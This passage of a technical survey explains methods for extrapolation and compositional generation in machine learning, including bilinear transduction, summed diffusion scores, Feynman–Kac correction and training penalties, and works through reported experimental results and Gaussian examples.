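Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, found another way to reach values outside the training range. Their method describes the target as a training value, called the anchor, plus a difference. With training radii from 5 to 20, a request for 25 can become 15 + 10. The anchor 15 is familiar, and so is the difference 10, because it separates training radii such as 10 and 20. Only the combination is new:

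| Anchor | Difference of 5 | Difference of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 15 | 20 | 25, unseen |

The model still needs a rule to fill in the missing cell. Suppose it has to predict r², the disc's area divided by π. The three known values are 225, 400 and 400. An additive rule gives 400 + 400 − 225 = 575, and a multiplicative rule gives 400 × 400 / 225 ≈ 711. The right answer is 625. With anchor a and difference d,

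(a + d)² = a² + 2ad + d²,

which has three terms, each a function of the anchor times a function of the difference.

The method, called bilinear transduction, allows several such terms. It predicts

h(x) = f₁(x − x′)g₁(x′) + … + f_p(x − x′)g_p(x′),

where x′ is the anchor and neural networks learn the functions f and g from pairs of training points. The number of terms p limits the rank of the table of anchors and differences. A low rank means that a few functions of the anchor and the difference account for the whole table, so known cells can determine missing ones. A sine wave needs only two terms, because sin(a + d) = sin a cos d + cos a sin d.

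Netanyahu and colleagues proved a bound on the error for new combinations. The true function must have the assumed form, the training pairs must cover the other three blocks of the table, and the terms must all vary independently enough to learn. If the training error is small enough, then

test error ≤ training error × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴).

Here κ measures how well the training pairs cover the required combinations, M is the largest size of a prediction, and σ² measures how strongly the weakest term varies. The bound can be very loose. With κ = 2 and M/σ = 10, it allows the test error to be about 2.6 million times the training error.

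In experiments, the method extrapolated periodic functions accurately but did much worse on polynomials. Low rank alone does not explain this gap, since a polynomial of degree k needs only k + 1 terms. The method can also extrapolate only about the width of the training range beyond that range, because it relies on differences between inputs that were seen in training. For training radii from 5 to 20, the largest difference is 15, so it cannot go beyond 35.

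The method also helped a simulated robot push objects to goals outside the training area. The average final error was 0.02, compared with 0.258 for an ordinary neural network and 0.159 for a model that used anchors and differences but not the sum of products. On an easier reaching task, a linear model did as well as the method.

These models predicted numbers and actions, so they are indirect evidence about image generators. The method also needs a representation of the data in which subtraction is meaningful, and Netanyahu and colleagues list this requirement among its main limitations. Subtracting one requested radius from another is easy, but the output pixels would also have to follow the assumed formula.

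Netanyahu's MIT doctoral thesis, *Methods for Generalization Under Distribution Shift* (2025), applies the idea to predicting properties of materials and molecules outside known ranges. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) uses it in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions.

### Can anyone check the assumptions?

The main objection to all these guarantees is that their assumptions concern cases for which there are no data. Zhang and colleagues say that assumptions about the form of a function are hard to verify from observations. The same objection applies to their own assumptions, because we cannot tell from the training data whether "peacock" and "eating ice cream" are independent given the features in the missing pictures.

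Researchers can test an assumption by withholding cases they already have. Mahajan and colleagues did this with classifiers based on additive energies. One dataset, Waterbirds, combines two types of bird with two backgrounds, giving four groups. They withheld each group from training in turn and measured the classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst. This accuracy averaged 78.7%, compared with 86.0% when all four groups were in training. For an ordinary classifier, it fell from 62.3% to 43.0%. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the additive method's accuracy fell from 74.7% to an average of 58.7%, and to 31.0% for the group whose removal lowered it most. Additivity was therefore a more useful assumption for some data than for others, although these results concern classification, not generation.

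The same check works for a single factor. A team with discs of radius 5 to 20 could train a model on radii up to 16 and test whether its outputs stay correct up to 20. Success would make the assumption more credible at radius 25, but the relation could still change after 20.

Extra data can also expose a false assumption. An additive table with three rows and three columns has five free parameters. If eight of its nine cells are known, five well-chosen cells determine the rest, and the other three known cells are independent checks. A mismatch larger than the measurement error would show that the table is not additive, but even a perfect match would not rule out an interaction that occurs only in the ninth cell.

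Evidence from outside the dataset sometimes supports extrapolation too. We have good reason to believe that light from two independent lamps adds up, because physicists have tested this in many other situations. The rule for a disc's area comes from geometry and needs no measurements of large discs. We have much less reason to expect the effects of a drug and a cell type to add up in an untested combination.

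An uncertain assumption can still help researchers decide what to measure next. In the example with two separate groups of shapes and colours, adding green squares to the data would connect the groups. If the energies are additive, the data would then determine what yellow circles look like, and researchers could test that prediction against a few real pictures of yellow circles.

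## Why can combining learned distributions fail?

With the additive energies of Mahajan and colleagues, three known distributions determine a fourth. A generator still has to sample from the fourth, and its learned scores may be wrong where those samples should lie. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues studied this problem in diffusion models in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026).

### Two drugs and a baseline

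Suppose a laboratory has pictures of untreated cells, cells treated with drug 1 and cells treated with drug 2, and wants to generate pictures of cells that received both drugs. Call the three known distributions P₀, P₁ and P₂. Each cell has upstream features u and downstream features v that depend on u, so the untreated cells follow P₀(u)P₀(v | u). Drug 1 changes only the distribution of u, and drug 2 changes only how v depends on u.

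If each drug has the same effect whether or not the other is present, cells that received both follow P₁(u)P₂(v | u). Multiplying P₁ by P₂ gives this distribution and one unwanted copy of P₀. The target is therefore

P(x) ∝ P₁(x)P₂(x) / P₀(x).

Soiffer and colleagues call this a weighted composition. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns it into a sum of scores:

s = s₁ + s₂ − s₀.

A diffusion model trained on all three conditions can compute every term on the right. A popular shortcut uses this sum in the ordinary sampler at every step, with no further training.

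### Two sources of error

Adding learned scores can fail even if every score is perfect. A diffusion sampler needs the target's score at each noise level, but the sum is generally correct only for clean data, because combining noisy distributions is not the same as combining the clean ones and then adding noise. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) makes the same point about averaging the scores of several diffusion models.

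*Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) describes a related failure in planners that join short segments into a long plan by averaging scores where the segments overlap. Suppose a shared step can be near +1 or −1. If one segment's scores push the step towards +1 and the next segment's push it towards −1, they nearly cancel and leave the step near 0, which neither segment would produce alone. If ten segments each took one of the two values independently and with equal probability, all ten would match in only one plan in 512 on average.

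The other source of error is the learned scores, which are unreliable if the target's samples lie where P₀, P₁ and P₂ all have very low density. Soiffer and colleagues show that the total error is at most the sum of the sampler's error and the error from the learned scores, so a perfect sampler would remove only part of it.

### A Gaussian example

Two of their theorems make an example easy to calculate. Let P₁ and P₂ be Gaussian distributions in the plane, centred at zero with variance 1 in every direction, and let P₀ be the same but with variance 1/1.9, or about 0.53. Combining them adds the inverse variances of P₁ and P₂ and subtracts that of P₀. The target's inverse variance is 1 + 1 − 1.9 = 0.1, so its variance is 10.

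The deterministic sampler with summed scores instead multiplies and divides the variances, which gives 1 × 1 × 1.9 = 1.9 even with perfect scores. The discrepancy builds up at intermediate noise levels. When noise makes up half of the mixture, the summed score is that of a distribution with variance 1.45, while the noisy target has variance 5.5.

The learned scores would also be unreliable, because the training data would include few or no points in a region where many target samples fall. The squared distance of a target sample from the centre averages 20, and 37% of target samples exceed that average. A sample from P₁ exceeds it with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, so a training set of 10,000 samples from P₁ would contain no such point about 64% of the time. A sample from P₀ exceeds it with a probability of only about one in 180 million.

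Subtracting scores also magnifies small errors. If the network overestimates the size of P₀'s score by 1% everywhere, the combined variance rises from 10 to 12.3. A 5% error raises it to 200. Above about 5.3%, the combined formula no longer defines a probability distribution, because its value grows with distance from the centre.

### Feynman–Kac correction

*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that reduces the sampler's error. The method generates K samples, called particles, in parallel and gives each one a weight. The weight rises where the summed score would produce too few samples and falls where it would produce too many. After each step, the method tends to copy particles with high weights and drop those with low weights. This resembles the reweighting in a Boltzmann generator, but it happens throughout sampling.

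For the target P₁P₂/P₀, the logarithm of a particle's weight changes during sampling at the rate

(σ²/2)(|s₁ + s₂ − s₀|² − |s₁|² − |s₂|² + |s₀|²),

apart from a constant that is the same for every particle. Here σ is the strength of the fresh noise at that step. In the Gaussian example, this rate is higher for particles farther from the centre, so the method copies them more often and the distribution widens towards the target. The formula uses only scores that the sampler has already calculated. With a single particle there is nothing to copy or drop, and the method reduces to the shortcut.

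Skreta and colleagues derived their method assuming exact scores, but it also helped with learned ones. They tested it on the text-to-image model SDXL with eight prompts for two objects in different colours. An automatic measure of how well the images followed the prompt rose from 0.16 to 0.28 with a version of the method that weakened the weights to keep the images varied. Without that change, the images in a batch were nearly identical.

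They also generated molecules meant to bind to two proteins at once, for 14 pairs of proteins. With other settings unchanged, the correction improved the average docking score from −8.2 to −8.6 for the first protein in each pair and from −8.1 to −8.7 for the second, where a lower score means a better predicted fit. The molecules' diversity score fell from 0.88 to 0.81. The target distribution multiplied the two models' distributions without dividing by a baseline, so likely samples had to be reasonably probable under both models.

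### When correction makes the result worse

Soiffer and colleagues ran the correction on Gaussians with both learned and exact scores, which separates the two errors. P₁ had variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and P₂ had the reverse. They varied P₀. The table gives the distance between the generated samples and the target (lower is better), averaged over 30 training runs with 10,000 training samples.

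| Variance of P₀ | Variance of target | Learned scores, 1 particle | Learned scores, 256 particles | Exact scores, 1 particle | Exact scores, 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.395 | 2.821 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| 1.1 | 5.24 | 0.852 | 2.832 | 0.638 | 0.082 |

When P₀ has variance 10 or 1, it matches either P₁ or P₂ in each direction. The matching scores cancel at every noise level, so the sum stays exact and there is no sampler error to correct. Soiffer and colleagues proved that exact scores give every particle the same weight in such cases.

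Learned scores do not cancel perfectly, so the weights depend only on the network's errors. These errors were small for a narrow target, and the correction did little. With a target variance of 10, copying particles according to these errors raised the distance from 0.395 to 2.821, even with a limit on how fast the weights could change.

The last row is the clearest evidence that the learned scores caused the failure. The same correction reduced the distance from 0.638 to 0.082 with exact scores but raised it from 0.852 to 2.832 with learned ones. More training data helped only partly. With P₀ at variance 1 and a single particle, the distance fell from 0.966 with 100 training samples to 0.395 with 10,000, but this was still about 3.5 times the distance with exact scores.

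Correction sometimes helped even when the target was unfamiliar. In another test, the sources were mixtures of Gaussian clusters, and the target lay where all of them had low density. With learned scores, using 16 particles reduced the distance from 3.96 to 2.17, though it rose again to 2.67 with 256. The sampler's error was so large that correcting it helped despite the poor scores.

Training a separate network for each source gave even better results on this test. With 256 particles, the distance was 1.36, slightly below the 1.46 obtained with exact scores. By a second measure, the separate networks were still about seven times as far from the target as the exact scores. The first result is still an exception to the pattern in the table.

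### Couches, paintings and tables

To test more realistic pictures, Soiffer and colleagues used a text-to-image generator to make photographs of rooms. Each room was empty or contained a couch, a second object, or both. The second object was either a painting, which hangs on the wall away from the couch, or a coffee table, which takes up floor space the couch could occupy. They then trained a diffusion model on three mixtures of these images.

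In the familiar setting, the baseline contained all four kinds of room equally often. Almost all the rooms in one condition had a couch, and almost all the rooms in the other had a second object, either a painting or a table. About half the rooms in each condition had both objects. The formula gives 96% of the target's probability to rooms with both. The shortcut usually drew the couch and painting correctly but often failed with the couch and table. In the examples shown, using 16 particles produced both objects for both pairs.

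In the unfamiliar setting, the objects often appeared alone and the pictures became more distorted. Couches and tables never appeared together. Soiffer and colleagues attribute this to poor scores for rooms with both objects, which they say dominate the target. However, the mixtures they describe lead to a different target:

| Room | P₀ | P₁ | P₂ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 95% | 1.7% | 1.7% | Below 0.1% |
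| Couch only | 1.7% | 95% | 1.7% | 49.6% |
| Second object only | 1.7% | 1.7% | 95% | 49.6% |
| Both | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

The last column is P₁ times P₂ divided by P₀, scaled to add up to 100%. With these proportions, a correct sampler would almost always draw a single object, so the distortions are evidence of failure but the missing objects are not. The experiment also has no numerical scores, so the Gaussian tests support the argument much more strongly.

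### Unseen scenes that do combine

Combining distributions can succeed even when the correct output has low density under every source. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on computer-rendered scenes with a single object at a given location. They then added the scores for several locations, using an empty scene as the baseline. The combined scores produced scenes with several objects in the right places, although no source distribution included a scene with more than one. Quality declined as the number of objects approached nine, partly because of shadows and overlap.

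Summed scores provably work when each source changes only its own group of pixels in an independent background, a condition closely related to local conditional scores. In each region, all but one of the scores then cancel against the baseline at every noise level.

Combining learned distributions can fail when the baseline does not fit the distributions being combined. When Bradley and colleagues replaced their baseline of an empty scene with scenes containing one object at a random location, the combination failed and often produced no objects at all. Colours were also difficult to combine: yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. More elaborate samplers did not help.

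The theorem assumes exact scores, so it does not explain why learned scores worked for scenes with several objects. One possible reason is that a single network may make the same error in s₁ and s₀, so the subtraction also cancels the error. This would fit another result of Soiffer and colleagues, in which separate networks had a distance of 0.764, compared with 0.395 for one shared network, with P₀ at variance 1 and a single particle.

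### A conjecture about sampling methods

Soiffer and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that in some well-motivated settings no method applied only at sampling time can efficiently produce samples from the target distribution. Their experiments tested one correction method on one kind of weighted composition, using ordinary diffusion models not trained specifically for new combinations.

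In *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) proved that a related task is hard. The task is to generate samples that fit a given measurement, such as a picture with a missing part. The proof relies on a basic assumption of cryptography, that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Under this assumption, every algorithm takes more than polynomial time on some cases, even though sampling without the measurement is fast. This does not prove the conjecture of Soiffer and colleagues, which is mainly about scores that are wrong because the training data did not cover the target.

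An extra assumption can sometimes make up for the missing data. Someone who knew that the three sources were Gaussian could estimate their variances from ordinary samples and calculate the target directly. If P₀ has variance 1, 10,000 samples of each source would typically give an error of about 20% in the target's variance, because the calculation subtracts two nearly equal estimates. A million samples would reduce the error to about 2%. The conjecture is therefore plausible only for methods that don't know how the distributions continue where data is missing.

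### Finding concepts at test time

In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report more success with pretrained models. Their method takes one picture of an unseen combination, adds noise to it at several levels, then follows the model's score uphill to nearby peaks of the learned density. These peaks look like clean pictures and serve as prototypes. The method selects three that together match the original picture well, weighting each more heavily at the pixels where it fits best. It combines them into a Gaussian distribution that guides the diffusion sampler.

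One test used coloured digits on coloured backgrounds, with 120 of the 160 combinations in the training data. The table gives a combined score for the quality and variety of the generated pictures, compared with other pictures of the same unseen combination. Higher scores are better. The last row shows the results when the model was also fine-tuned on 256 of its own generated pictures.

| Method | Coloured digits | Faces |
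|---|---|---|
| Nearest training class | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Small variations on the given picture | 0% | 20.2% |
| Combined prototypes | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Combined prototypes with fine-tuning | 76.3% | 24.7% |

The gain on digits is large. On faces, the prototypes alone scored lower than varying the given picture, though they did better on some other measures. The method receives an example of the target, so it is not zero-shot.

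These targets are much easier than the wide Gaussian. Every digit and colour had appeared in training, and each unseen type of face differed from some training type in only one attribute. The method also builds its prototypes from peaks of the learned density, where the score is most likely to be accurate, so it can succeed without reliable scores far from the training data.

Wang and colleagues also tried two new background colours, black and white, after training only on dark backgrounds. The method reproduced a digit on black, but with a white background the prototypes drifted back to the dark training colours and the generated pictures broke down into speckles. The method failed even though it had been given a picture of the target, which supports the view that the learned scores contained too little information about such bright backgrounds.

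### Changing the training

Soiffer and colleagues suggest changing the model's architecture or training instead of only its sampler. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, tried this with a penalty that makes the scores fit the sum more closely. For two attributes a and b, such as a digit and its colour, the penalty is the average of

|s(x | a, b) − s(x | a) − s(x | b) + s(x)|².

They argue that missing combinations also distort the distributions for single attributes. If the digit 4 appears in only a few colours during training, the model's distribution for "4" will contain mostly those colours. Adding the score for another colour then combines two distributions that barely overlap.

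On coloured digits with many combinations missing, adding an ordinary model's scores produced the requested digit and colour 7.4% of the time, compared with 33.1% when the same model was asked directly for the combination. With the penalty, adding scores succeeded 52.4% of the time. On pictures of simple objects with six attributes, the penalty raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 51.6% to 91.1%.

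The results for faces were mixed. Gaudi and colleagues removed smiling men from the training data and then added the scores for "smiling" and "male". The penalty brought the pictures closer to real photographs of smiling men, but lowered the share that a classifier recognised as both smiling and male from 10.6% to 8.8%. Separate models for each attribute reached 24.2%, but their pictures were less realistic than those from the model with the penalty.
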